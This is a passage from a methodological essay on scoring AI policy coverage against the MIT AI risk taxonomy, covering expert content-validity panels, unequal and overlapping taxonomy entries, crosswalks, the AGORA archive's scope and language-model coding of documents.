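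Doing better than chance is a weak standard. In a panel of 40, an entry can pass even if 14 experts don't consider it essential. A longer list also makes it more likely that some entries will pass by chance. If 13 experts rated all 24 MIT entries by flipping coins, about one entry would pass on average. The formula treats "useful, but not essential" the same as "not necessary", so it's worth publishing the count for each of the three ratings along with the ratio.

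### Essential for what?

It is more useful to ask experts whether a risk is essential for judging if this kind of instrument is adequate than whether it is essential to AI policy in general. They could defend almost any entry as essential to AI policy in general, because every risk is somebody's responsibility.

Which taxonomy entries are relevant depends on the instrument. For a law on frontier models, a panel would probably choose the entries on dangerous capabilities, on cyberattacks and weapons, and on AI pursuing its own goals, because a developer can test for these before releasing a model. For a law on algorithms that screen job applicants, it would probably choose unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, privacy and lack of transparency. The hiring law doesn't need to cover weapons, because software that ranks CVs won't help anyone make them.

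This can change a score substantially. Suppose a panel finds seven entries essential for hiring laws, and one hiring law addresses six of them and no other entries. The law scores 6 out of 24 (25%) on the full taxonomy but 6 out of 7 (86%) on the entries that matter for its purpose. Wallach and colleagues argue more generally that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check its validity again for each new use.

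A narrower list is also easier to abuse. If the panel takes a law's purpose from its opening article, a government can score 100% by promising very little. The panel should agree on what a law of this kind is responsible for before anyone reads the text. Someone also has to check coverage across all of the country's policy instruments together. A panel could reasonably excuse both the frontier law and the hiring law from dealing with environmental harm, but if panels excuse every instrument, none is responsible for that risk.

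### Relevance, and agreement by luck

Nurse researchers typically evaluate their questionnaires with a different measure, the content validity index. Experts rate how relevant each item is, commonly from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The item-level index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who rate the item 3 or 4.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, correct for this by converting the index into a modified kappa:

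**kappa = (I-CVI − p) ÷ (1 − p)**

Here *p* is the probability that exactly that many experts would rate the item relevant if each decided by a coin flip. In the invented example below, six experts have rated how relevant four of the MIT entries are to judging a hiring-algorithm law.

| Entry (invented ratings) | Six ratings | I-CVI | p | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
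| Loss of privacy | 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Overreliance | 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

For privacy, five of the six experts (0.83) gave a 3 or a 4. Six coin flips have 64 possible outcomes, and exactly five coins come up heads in six of them, so *p* is 6 ÷ 64, or 0.09. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.09), or 0.82 using unrounded inputs. Researchers often consider a kappa above 0.74 excellent.

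Lawshe's test is stricter. It requires a panel of six to be unanimous, so five votes for "essential" would fail. If all six voted at random with even odds, "essential" would get five or more votes 11% of the time. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement but doesn't test whether the panel is large enough to rule chance out, and six people are too few unless they all agree.

An index can also be calculated for the whole list, but its value depends on the method. *The content validity index* (2006), a review of practice in nursing research, found that some researchers average the item scores while others use the share of items on which every expert agreed. It wasn't always clear which method they had used. For the invented ratings, the average is 0.67 and the share with full agreement is 0.25.

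Either figure can hide the item that needs attention. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), six experts reviewed a scheme for grading how much danger a chatbot's user is in. The scheme's average score met the study's threshold of 0.90, but only four of the six experts accepted the definition of "early signs", the level where ordinary distress starts to become clinical risk. That item scored 0.67, below the threshold of 0.80 for a single item. The researchers reported the disagreement and revised their materials after the experts' comments, which was more useful than the average.

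### Has an AI risk taxonomy been through this?

No AI risk taxonomy in the preprint literature seems to come with a content validity ratio or a content validity index, though an example may have been published in another field's journals. The chatbot study applied the method to AI safety, but its experts judged a severity scale for one kind of danger, not a list of risks.

The closest case is *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), which asked a small panel of senior engineering managers whether they recognised its seven dimensions of risk, along with some profiles and scenarios, from their own teams. They recognised the item in 90 of 94 ratings. This is encouraging, but a manager can recognise a risk without thinking it essential, and the ratings are not independent because each manager gave many of them. The paper acknowledges these limits and leaves a larger panel,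 with agreement corrected for chance, for later work.

Other teams have used experts less formally. For *Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), senior researchers met every two weeks to review a taxonomy of 19 data risks. These reviews may have improved the taxonomy a lot, but they produced no figures that an outsider can check. The MIT team asked experts to recommend documents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe the taxonomy's risks could be, but they took its 24 entries as given.

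Asking people to rate the taxonomy's entries would probably not cost much. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), eight people each reviewed a set of scenarios about AI failures for a $50 gift card, in a median time of 45 minutes. Having a panel of 20 rate the MIT entries for one kind of law would be a small project, and we would learn more from it about the coverage scores of such laws than from another round of scoring.

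### What a panel can miss

The most serious weakness of a panel is that it rates the entries in front of it. If the taxonomy in the invented example had contained nothing but unfair discrimination, its index would have been a perfect 1.00. Both the CVR and the index measure whether the items are relevant, not whether they represent the whole subject. (They also don't show whether entries overlap or differ in size, which matters once someone starts counting them.)

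Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the experts to write down the risks they expect before showing them the list. They can also gather material from people with direct experience. Beck's *Ensuring Content Validity* describes a questionnaire on postpartum depression whose items came from qualitative studies. Five specialists and a focus group of 15 nurses then reviewed it. For a hiring law, researchers would similarly start by interviewing rejected applicants, recruiters and employment lawyers, then bring in the panel. Even so, someone who has never seen two AI agents collude is unlikely to list collusion unprompted.

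Results also depend on who does the judging. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), a study of which occupations AI could take over, people from technology and risk management scored the risk of handing over the same kinds of work, and the risk managers gave much harsher scores. "Expert" can also mean many things. The eight reviewers who received gift cards were five PhD students, two master's students and one assistant professor, all aged between 18 and 34. They may have judged the scenarios well, but they shouldn't be the only ones to decide what a pensions regulator should worry about.

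No panel is neutral, but its organisers can choose members to suit the instrument, publish who they were, and report the votes by group. If unions call an entry essential and software vendors don't, that disagreement is a finding about the entry, which an overall ratio near zero would hide. The organisers can also easily recalculate the results without each group in turn, to see which entries are kept only because of who was invited.

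Finally, experts can agree and be wrong. Suppose we treat the 74 frameworks in the MIT collection as a panel and count each mention of a risk as a vote to include it. Multi-agent risks would have a CVR of (5 − 37) ÷ 37, or −0.86, and AI welfare would have −0.95. Only five of the 24 entries would have a majority. This comparison is imperfect, since leaving a risk out is not the same as voting against it. But many of the people who would sit on a real panel wrote those frameworks, and in early 2024 they might well have voted to remove the multi-agent entry.

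A vote is good evidence of what informed people currently think a law should address, which is most of what we need to choose the entries for scoring a hiring law. A vote against an entry is much weaker evidence that the risk isn't real. If an entry fails the vote, we should exclude it from that law's score but keep it in the taxonomy, with the vote and its date beside it, so the next panel can reconsider it.

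## Check that the entries can be counted as equals

The basic score counts every entry equally, but the entries in the MIT taxonomy differ in size, describe different kinds of things and sometimes overlap. Any of these problems can change which of two policies scores higher, even if a panel has confirmed that every entry belongs on the list.

### A ranking that depends on where the lines fall

The taxonomy has three entries for discrimination and toxicity but only one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That entry covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the entry ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools.

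Suppose Policy A is an equality law that addresses only the three discrimination and toxicity entries, and Policy B is a security law that addresses only cyberattacks and all the weapons in the definition. A scores 3 out of 24 and B scores 1 out of 24, so A looks three times as comprehensive.

Now suppose the taxonomy's designers had given B's subject five entries: cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The taxonomy would have 28 entries, and B would address five of them.

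| How we count | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 entries | 3/24 = 12.5% | 1/24 = 4.2% | A |
| 28 entries, with B's entry split into five | 3/28 = 10.7% | 5/28 = 17.9% | B |
| 7 domains | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/7 = 14.3% | Neither |

Nobody has changed a word of either policy. The domain count produces a tie because each policy stays within one domain.

The same thing happens with any split. Suppose a taxonomy has *N* entries, a policy addresses *c* of them, and the designers divide one entry into *k* parts. The new score is

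**(c + k − 1) ÷ (N + k − 1)** if the policy addresses every part, or

**c ÷ (N + k − 1)** if it addresses none of them.

The split therefore raises the score of a policy that specialises in the divided subject and lowers the score of every policy that ignores it. B's score equals A's when the designers split B's entry into three, and exceeds it when they split the entry into four.

The MIT team moved boundaries like these while building the taxonomy. One of the drafts that Slattery and colleagues published has a separate entry for lethal autonomous weapons, which the final version includes under weapons. The same draft has four entries on discrimination and offensive content, while the final version has three. On that draft, A would have scored 4 out of 24 and B 2 out of 24.

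Specialists can divide a subject much further. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists 37 sub-categories of risk related to machine identities, the accounts and access keys that AI systems use to get into other software. If those 37 replaced the MIT entry on attacks on AI systems, the taxonomy would grow from 24 entries to 60. The coverage of a rule on access keys that addressed all 37 would rise from 4% to 62%.

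It's hard to say how many entries a subject deserves, because its size can be measured in several ways. The three discrimination and toxicity entries hold 14% of the 1,725 risks in the MIT database and the weapons entry holds 5%, so three entries to one is about right if size means the number of risks. The ratio looks wrong if size means potential harm, since the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe of the 24 entries.

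*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* tells auditors to split a risk that takes two different methods to assess, and to merge two risks they would always test together. Policy scorers could adapt this rule by splitting an entry when its parts need different measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop someone from making a pathogen, but it does nothing about malware, so scorers would split the weapons entry. One audit of a hiring system can reveal both unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups, so they would probably merge those two entries.

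### Causes, hazards and outcomes on one list

Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by how they come about. The Domain Taxonomy, which supplies the 24 entries, is supposed to sort them by their effects, but it also includes causes and hazards. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are causes. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, something that could cause harm but may never do so. "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality" is an outcome.

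Several entries can therefore be links in one chain of events. Suppose two companies race each other, one releases a model after too little testing, the model turns out to be good at writing malware, and a gang uses it to shut down a hospital. The entries for competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks all apply. A law banning the release of untested models could break the chain near its start, but a coder might give it only one tick. A strategy paper that described the whole chain and proposed no action would get three ticks if mentions count.

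"Governance failure" is especially hard to score because a law is itself governance, so a generous coder could tick the entry for every AI law. Slattery and colleagues describe it more specifically, as unclear liability when AI systems fail, rules that lag behind the technology, and regulators who know less than the companies they oversee. A codebook could require a law to have a provision on at least one of these problems to be counted as covering the entry.

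The Eticas paper criticizes most taxonomies for mixing different kinds of entry, such as "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Its own taxonomy reserves subcategories for harms and lists under each harm the ways it can occur. For example, the subcategory for unequal outcomes for protected groups has four of these mechanisms, including barriers for disabled people and worse service for some groups. A flat list might have made each mechanism a separate entry and given a disability law and an equality law very different scores.

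Even Eticas doesn't cleanly separate its categories. It lists governance, which covers missing documentation and unclear accountability, as a main category alongside discrimination. But poor governance is a cause of discrimination, since according to the paper, systems end up discriminating because no process required anyone to check them for fairness.

The causes should stay in the taxonomy, since a parliament may find it easier to slow a race between five companies than to deal with all its consequences. Labelling each entry as a cause, a hazard or an outcome, and publishing a separate count for each, would let readers see whether a policy tries to prevent harm, deal with it afterwards, or both.

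### One clause, two ticks

If a law requires developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, should the coder tick "weapons", "dangerous capabilities" or both?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tries to separate weapons and cyberattacks from dangerous capabilities. A harm belongs in the first category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could come about through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. But AI help with a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both", according to the study. A single clause on this would therefore give the law a score of 8.3% (2 out of 24) if the coder ticks both categories, but 4.2% if the coder ticks only one.

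The MIT team faced the same problem when it sorted its 1,725 risks. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, fits both the misinformation domain and the malicious actors domain. The team put each risk under the single most relevant entry. That works for a one-line description of a risk, but a coder who reads a whole law and marks every entry it touches can count one risk under several entries unless the codebook limits each risk to one.

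Overlap can be measured, at least roughly. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* compared the wording of its workplace risk categories on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. The average similarity between categories was 0.01, and 99.9% of pairs of sub-categories fell below the chosen threshold of 0.30. Because differently worded definitions can mean the same thing, the researchers also used a language model to compare meanings, and the average was 0.24.

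These numbers are reassuring, but a few serious overlaps would barely change the average, because the 24 MIT entries form 276 pairs and nearly all of them are as unrelated as privacy and environmental harm. Similar definitions are also only indirect evidence of the real problem, which is that one clause can count towards two entries. A more direct check is to have coders tick every entry that applies to each clause in a sample, then see which entries they repeatedly tick together.

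### What taxonomy designers ask for

Information systems researchers have a standard method for building taxonomies, which comes from *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013). They proposed it as a remedy for what *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) calls "ad-hoc" taxonomy building.

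In this method, a taxonomy has several dimensions, such as who causes a risk and when it occurs, and each dimension has two or more characteristics. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which follows the method, states that the characteristics should be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. As *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* explains, every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension.

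The designer sorts some objects, revises the categories and repeats until certain ending conditions are met. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), a taxonomy of beginners' programming mistakes, lists the conditions it used. The objective ones are that the designer has examined all the objects or a representative sample, that no category was added, merged or split in the last round, and that the taxonomy contains no duplicates. The others require judgement about whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive and easy to extend, whether it separates objects in ways that matter, and whether we can learn something about the objects from it.

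The MIT taxonomy would have failed one of the objective ending conditions, which calls for another round after an entry is split. In the last round before the first release, the team split the entry on AI pursuing its own goals into two, which created "dangerous capabilities", and then declared the taxonomy complete. The team used a different method and didn't have to follow this rule, but with another round they might have noticed the unclear border between the new entry and the one on weapons.

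A taxonomy can meet all of these conditions and still be unsuitable for counting, because none of them requires categories of equal size. Botanists put tens of thousands of orchid species in one family and the ginkgo in a family of its own. This causes problems only when someone rates gardens by the number of families they contain.

Slattery and colleagues observe that many risk taxonomies deliberately put comprehensiveness ahead of exclusivity and let risks span several categories. A risk has a cause, a means, a victim and a type of harm, and people look for it under all of these. Someone worried about bioweapons may turn to "weapons" or to "dangerous capabilities", and a checklist that mentions them under both takes only a minute longer to read. The repetition becomes a problem only when someone adds up the ticks, because bioweapons are then counted twice.

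The Causal Taxonomy shows a drawback of mutually exclusive categories. It sorts each risk by who causes it, whether they intend it, and whether it occurs before or after release, with exactly one answer to each question. This works only because every question has an "other" option for cases that are mixed or unclear. About 20% of the risks were classed as "other" for who causes them, 25% for timing and 30% for intent. A coverage score with that many risks in "other" would not be very informative.

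### Matching one taxonomy to another

If the boundaries between a taxonomy's entries are partly arbitrary, it makes sense to try another taxonomy. Researchers first need a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the entries of one taxonomy to those of another. Eticas has mapped its taxonomy to 18 other frameworks and labels each match with terms from SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies.

| Match | What it means | Example from Eticas | Does a tick carry over? |
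|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two entries are interchangeable | Leakage of personal data, and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" | Yes |
| Close | They mean nearly the same | Unequal outcomes for protected groups, and the MIT entry on unfair discrimination | Usually, but reread the passage |
| Broader | The other entry covers this and more | Unequal outcomes for protected groups, and NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization" | To the broader entry, if addressing part of it is enough |
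| Narrower | The other entry covers only part of this | Leakage of personal data, and an EU AI Act provision on confidentiality attacks | Not to the narrower entry without rereading |

Exact matches are scarce. Of the ten mappings for the entry on unequal outcomes, nine are close, one is broader and none is exact. The paper explains that some of the other frameworks list activities, such as carrying out an impact assessment, and that an activity is a different kind of thing from a harm. The entry on leaked personal data has four exact matches out of seven in the version that Eticas tested. One of those four, the MIT entry, is not strictly exact, because it also covers a system that correctly guesses private facts it was never given.

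Two entries in one taxonomy can match a single entry in another. For example, the MIT taxonomy lists unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups separately, but both map to the Eticas subcategory on unequal outcomes. A law that addresses only these two risks would score 2 out of 24 (8.3%) on the MIT taxonomy and 1 out of 70 (1.4%) on the Eticas subcategories.

When many matches are inexact, we can't convert a score on one taxonomy into a score on another, because the result depends on how we count them. Eticas checked its own taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile and found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four, and a gap for intellectual property. That is 58% coverage if partial matches count for nothing and 92% if they count in full.

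A missing match needs checking too. Eticas reports no match between its category for agentic AI and anything in the MIT taxonomy. But the category has a sub-group on conflicting objectives and cascading failures among agents, which sounds much like the MIT entry on multi-agent risks. Eticas describes its mappings as tentative and updates them by hand, so it may have missed this one.

It also reports no match for its governance category, although the MIT taxonomy has "governance failure". This is easier to defend, because the Eticas category is mostly about accountability and record-keeping inside organisations, while the MIT entry is mostly about regulators who can't keep up. Slattery and colleagues warn that people use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk, so matching entries by their headings is unreliable.

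Software can do some of this work. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, which stores several taxonomies, including MIT's, in one database and records the links between their entries in a shared format. Users can add their own taxonomies, and the database now also includes the Eticas taxonomy.

A database of links can't make two taxonomies measure the same thing, though. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes IBM's own atlas as sorting risks by where they originate: training data, inference (when a trained model is in use), output, non-technical sources, and agents. A count on that list shows how many sources of risk a policy deals with, not how many kinds of harm it addresses. The best use of a crosswalk is to find the passages that a coder should reread under the second taxonomy.

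### Recount before comparing

Slattery and colleagues published which entries each of their documents mentions, so anyone can try different ways of counting. The table below shows the results of different counts for the British, American and Chinese documents from the first section and for the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which the MIT team used as its starting point.

The third row merges three pairs of overlapping entries: weapons and dangerous capabilities; unfair discrimination and unequal performance; and large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. The fourth row keeps those entries separate but removes two causes, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

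| How we count | British publication | NIST profile | Chinese framework | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 entries | 8 (33%) | 10 (42%) | 15 (63%) | 13 (54%) |
| 7 domains | 6 (86%) | 7 (100%) | 7 (100%) | 6 (86%) |
| 21 entries, overlaps merged | 6 (29%) | 10 (48%) | 14 (67%) | 12 (57%) |
| 22 entries, two causes removed | 8 (36%) | 10 (45%) | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |
| Range | 29–86% | 42–100% | 63–100% | 54–86% |

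The choice between counting entries and counting domains matters far more than the other changes. It reverses one ranking, since the Weidinger taxonomy ranks above the NIST profile in every count by entries but below it in the count by domains, because its 13 entries all fall within six domains.

The NIST profile scores higher than the British document in all four counts, by 8 to 19 points, even though their ranges in the last row overlap heavily (42–100% for NIST and 29–86% for the British document). The overlap could make the two look indistinguishable, so when comparing two documents, it's more useful to report the range of the difference than the range of each score.

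We can merge entries using only the published ticks, but to split one we have to go back to the texts. All four documents have a tick for weapons, for example, but the ticks don't show which weapons they mention. If we split that entry into five, the British publication could score anything from 8 out of 28 (29%) to 12 out of 28 (43%), and the NIST profile anything from 36% to 50%. The NIST profile kept its lead when we merged entries, but it might lose it after this split.

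A second taxonomy can change the order too. An invented law on the malicious use of AI addresses all three MIT entries on malicious actors, so it scores 3 out of 24 (12.5%) on the MIT taxonomy. A privacy law on how companies collect, protect and leak personal data scores 1 out of 24 (4.2%), or 2 if the coder also ticks the entry on attacks on AI systems.

Eticas has 21 sub-groups, roughly as many as the MIT taxonomy has entries, but it divides the subject differently. Three of them are about privacy, while malicious use would probably fall under just one, "harmful misuse". The privacy law now scores 3 out of 21 (14.3%) and the malicious-use law 1 out of 21 (4.8%). (A law on the energy that data centers consume would score zero, because the Eticas category for environmental impact has no sub-groups to count.)

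### In defence of the simple count

A simple count on a published taxonomy is transparent and hard to tune, which is the case against designing a better list with entries of equal size, one kind of thing per column and no overlap. Anyone can look up the 24 entries, read the document and check whether the count is 8, so researchers who disagree about other things can still agree on the number.

A custom list gives that up. A researcher who may split and merge freely can make policy A or policy B the winner, as the worked example showed, and can give a respectable reason either way. Even a well-meaning one may stop adjusting when the result looks right. Equal size is also a matter of judgement, so the improved list would be open to the same objections as the old one, only with fewer people familiar with it. (Asking experts to weight the entries doesn't avoid the problem, since splitting an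 entry can also change how much weight they give it.)

However, the choice of list can still bias the simple count. A fixed list prevents tuning only after someone has chosen it, and with at least 74 available, a researcher can pick one that suits a favourite policy. The MIT taxonomy's popularity is some protection, because people will ask why a study used a different one.

Before scoring anything, the researcher should write down the main taxonomy and level, a second taxonomy, and which entries to merge or split, with reasons. The researcher should then report the simple count first, followed by every planned recount, including any that contradict it. If the same policy leads in every count, the unequal entries probably didn't decide the comparison. If the leader changes between counts, the researcher should report that the two policies can't be ranked by coverage.

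## Decide which documents count and when a risk is addressed

Two researchers who use the same taxonomy can give the same country very different scores if they pick different documents or disagree about whether a passage addresses a risk.

### What the AGORA archive leaves out

Hung and colleagues and the MIT AI Risk Initiative both take their documents from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, a law, regulation or standard belongs in the archive if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI.

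General law usually fails that test. Securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law (the rules on compensation for harm) all apply to AI in some circumstances, but the archive excludes them. For example, it excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would accept a federal guidance document on how the Act applies to racially discriminatory AI. Only the guidance can then be counted as covering a risk, even though the Act creates the legal duty that the guidance explains.

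The Observatory has a good reason for this, because general law is "a potentially unbounded set" and lawyers can argue for years about whether an old statute applies to a chatbot. AGORA is the right collection for someone who wants to know how legislators have responded to modern machine learning. But the Observatory warns that the data can't replace a careful analysis of the rules for a particular region or sector.

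Even within its scope, the archive is meant to be complete only for US federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and for executive orders issued since then. Staff add documents from US states and other countries as they come across them, so a Brazilian rule may be missing only because nobody has added it yet.

The archive also splits some laws into several documents. The National Defense Authorization Act, a huge annual defence law, contains scattered provisions on AI, and AGORA's staff enter each one separately. An act with 20 such provisions adds 20 rows to the grid, while a comprehensive AI act of any length adds one. Splitting lowers the average score per document and increases the breadth of whatever defence bills discuss. This may partly explain why national security is among the archive's best-covered sectors.

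The archive also includes documents that are not in force. Of the documents that the CSET project classes as binding law, 44% are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals, according to a Substack summary of the project's April 2026 update. AGORA records each document's status, so researchers can easily filter out the defunct bills, and should do so before making claims about what the law requires.

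### How heavily regulated sectors come to look empty

Hung and colleagues found the largest mismatches between expert-rated vulnerability and coverage in finance and healthcare, which are among the most regulated parts of the American economy. They point out that AGORA may exclude many of the rules that govern these sectors.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race or sex, whether a loan officer or a model decides who gets a loan. The Act predates modern machine learning and doesn't mention it, so it falls outside AGORA's scope. A researcher who counts AGORA documents on discrimination in lending may find very few and report a gap.

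An archive of AI-specific documents will probably understate coverage most in the sectors with the most law, because legislators have the least reason to write an AI law where existing law already works. Suppose that older statutes protect bank customers against fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, and that no AI law mentions banks. No older law covers companion chatbots, but a new AI statute addresses two of their risks. If we count only the risks addressed in AI-specific documents, banking scores 0 and companion chatbots score 2, but if we count all the law, banking leads by 3 to 2.

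Hung and colleagues argue that the gap in finance and healthcare still deserves attention, because general rules may not deal with problems such as opaque automated decisions. They may well be right, but checking this requires reading the banking rules.

It is easy to forget which documents were counted when drawing conclusions about coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *sectors covered* page reports that hotels and restaurants are among the least covered sectors, and it presents the comparative neglect of consumer-facing industries as a "policy implication". Further down, it warns that the documents are mostly American and federal. Restaurants already have to follow hygiene, employment and consumer law, and it isn't obvious what an AI law for restaurants would add.

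Coding a country's entire body of law would take years, but a researcher only needs to check the empty cells. For each one, they could ask a lawyer in the relevant field which existing rule a victim would rely on. If the lawyer can name one, the researcher should report that the AI-specific documents don't cover the risk but that a general law applies, and give that law's title.

### A portfolio frozen on a stated date

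*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes scoring a country's whole portfolio of official instruments, which can include laws, regulations, strategies, guidance, budgets and institutional mandates. The framework was designed with seven countries and the European Union in mind.

The evaluator starts with an inventory that lists every instrument with its date and legal status. It also records the level of government, the cutoff date, the types of instrument included and how the evaluator will handle translations. The evaluator freezes the list and the search rules before scoring anything, so that nobody can add a document later to improve a weak result.

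The cutoff date also keeps analysts from counting policies together when they were never in force at the same time. In January 2025 the US government revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety and civil rights, and in July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan with different priorities. Without a cutoff date, an analyst could credit the US portfolio with both.

The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: risk governance and safety; effectiveness and feasibility; comprehensiveness and scope; user rights; and socioeconomic impact and innovation. Each criterion has several sub-criteria, and the evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 against an ordered description, or *anchor*. The examples in the last column are invented.

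| Score | Anchor | A portfolio's rules on reporting AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absent | A defined search finds no relevant provision | Nothing |
| 2. Minimal or vague | The portfolio acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment | A strategy that calls incident reporting "important" |
| 3. Basic or partial | A concrete provision has incomplete scope or authority, or lacks important detail | Hospitals must report incidents, but nobody else must |
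| 4. Substantial or clear | Clear provisions cover the main points and show how the commitment works | Every provider of a high-risk system must report to a named regulator |
| 5. Comprehensive | Detailed provisions specify who acts, how and within what scope, with review and enforcement where relevant | The same duty with a deadline, a standard form, fines and a yearly review |

The evaluator picks the highest anchor that the evidence as a whole supports, cites the provision and briefly explains the choice. A keyword search can help find a passage, but the evaluator must read the surrounding text to see whom the passage binds.

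Legal force gets its own sub-criterion. If each portfolio contained only the jurisdiction's best-known AI instrument, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would both score 5 for legal force because they are binding statutes. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would score 2 because it is voluntary official guidance, though it could still score high elsewhere for describing good practice in detail. On a scale like Franklin's, where the top score requires enforcement, one number covers both detail and legal force, so a detailed voluntary guide and a statute with little detail can be hard to tell apart.

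A score of 1 means that the evaluator searched properly and found nothing. If the evaluator couldn't settle the question, perhaps because a regulation has no reliable translation, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, if two of a criterion's three sub-criteria score 4 and the third is not scorable, the criterion scores 4.0. If the evaluator had given the third a 1 instead, the criterion would have scored 3.0.

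This is fairer to countries whose laws are hard for outsiders to read, but it could also give too high a score to a government that publishes only its best work. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore report the share of items the evaluator could score, and they withhold the overall score if a whole category cannot be scored. A reader comparing two countries should look at those shares first.

By default, each category gets 20% of the total, split equally among its criteria, and each criterion's share is split equally among its sub-criteria. The criterion closest to an ordinary coverage score, "range of risks addressed", is one of five in its category, so it counts for 4% of the total. An evaluator can use other weights, but has to declare and justify them before scoring and also report the default result. The averaging is a little awkward because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the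 step from 4 to 5, and Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers don't establish this.

The framework also leaves some of AGORA's problems to the evaluator. It can include general law, and its discussion of South Korea counts the personal data law as well as the AI act. But an evaluator who declared a narrow scope could still omit civil rights law. The default scope excludes law below the national level, which would understate coverage in the United States, where states supply many of the binding rules on AI. And because every score must be based on a published text, a regulator that works well through informal practice gets little credit.

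Nobody has yet applied the framework to complete portfolios. The scores for the EU, South Korea and Singapore only illustrate one sub-criterion, so we don't know whether two evaluators would agree on the rest. Prabhakar and colleagues want evaluators to score independently, calculate their agreement before discussing anything, and keep the original scores on record.

### How a language model scored a thousand documents

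An evaluator could spend weeks on one such portfolio. The largest coverage study used a language model to read the documents instead. In October 2025, CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot of what is now the MIT AI Governance Map. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 documents from AGORA. CSET's April 2026 update extended this to more than 1,000 documents and added categories such as legislative status and the stage of an AI system's life cycle.

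The model gives each document a score for each of the 24 entries in the MIT taxonomy.

| Score | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2 | Minimal | A brief mention, of a few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3 | Good | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

The pilot's scale had five levels. According to the Substack summary of the CSET update, the team moved to three because the shorter scale was more reliable, and also rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident. Trading detail for reliability is sensible, since a finer scale is of no use if coders can't apply it consistently.

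Some passages are still hard to score with the three levels. "No one may use a cloned voice to obtain money" is a specific measure, so it is more than a minimal mention, but it is one line long and has no procedures. A coder would probably give it a 2. A page of voluntary advice on voice cloning, with numbered steps, would get a 3. The rubric measures how much a document says about handling a risk, regardless of the document's legal force.

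Six documents are also very few for choosing a coder. They provide 144 scores (6 × 24), but most of the rare risks would hardly appear among them. The model found multi-agent risks in nine of the 684 federal documents. If the six pilot documents had been drawn at random from those 684, there would have been about an 8% chance that at least one mentioned these risks. The team can't have learned much from the pilot about how well a model recognises them.

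Neither CSET's announcement of the pilot nor Hung and colleagues' description of it gives figures for agreement between the models and the reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and uses spot checks in the meantime.

Members of the same initiative had mixed results with language models on a related task. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures against AI risks from 13 documents. They compared the models' lists with their own and found that the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so they did the extraction by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting a category, because a person reviewed every suggestion. Scoring 1,000 documents against 24 entries produces more than 24,000 scores, and nobody will review them all.

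### Too much credit for governance language

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model scores documents too highly when they use the language of governance. This affects the "governance failure" entry most, because a model that reacts to words like "oversight" will mark that risk as addressed in a document that merely sets up a committee.

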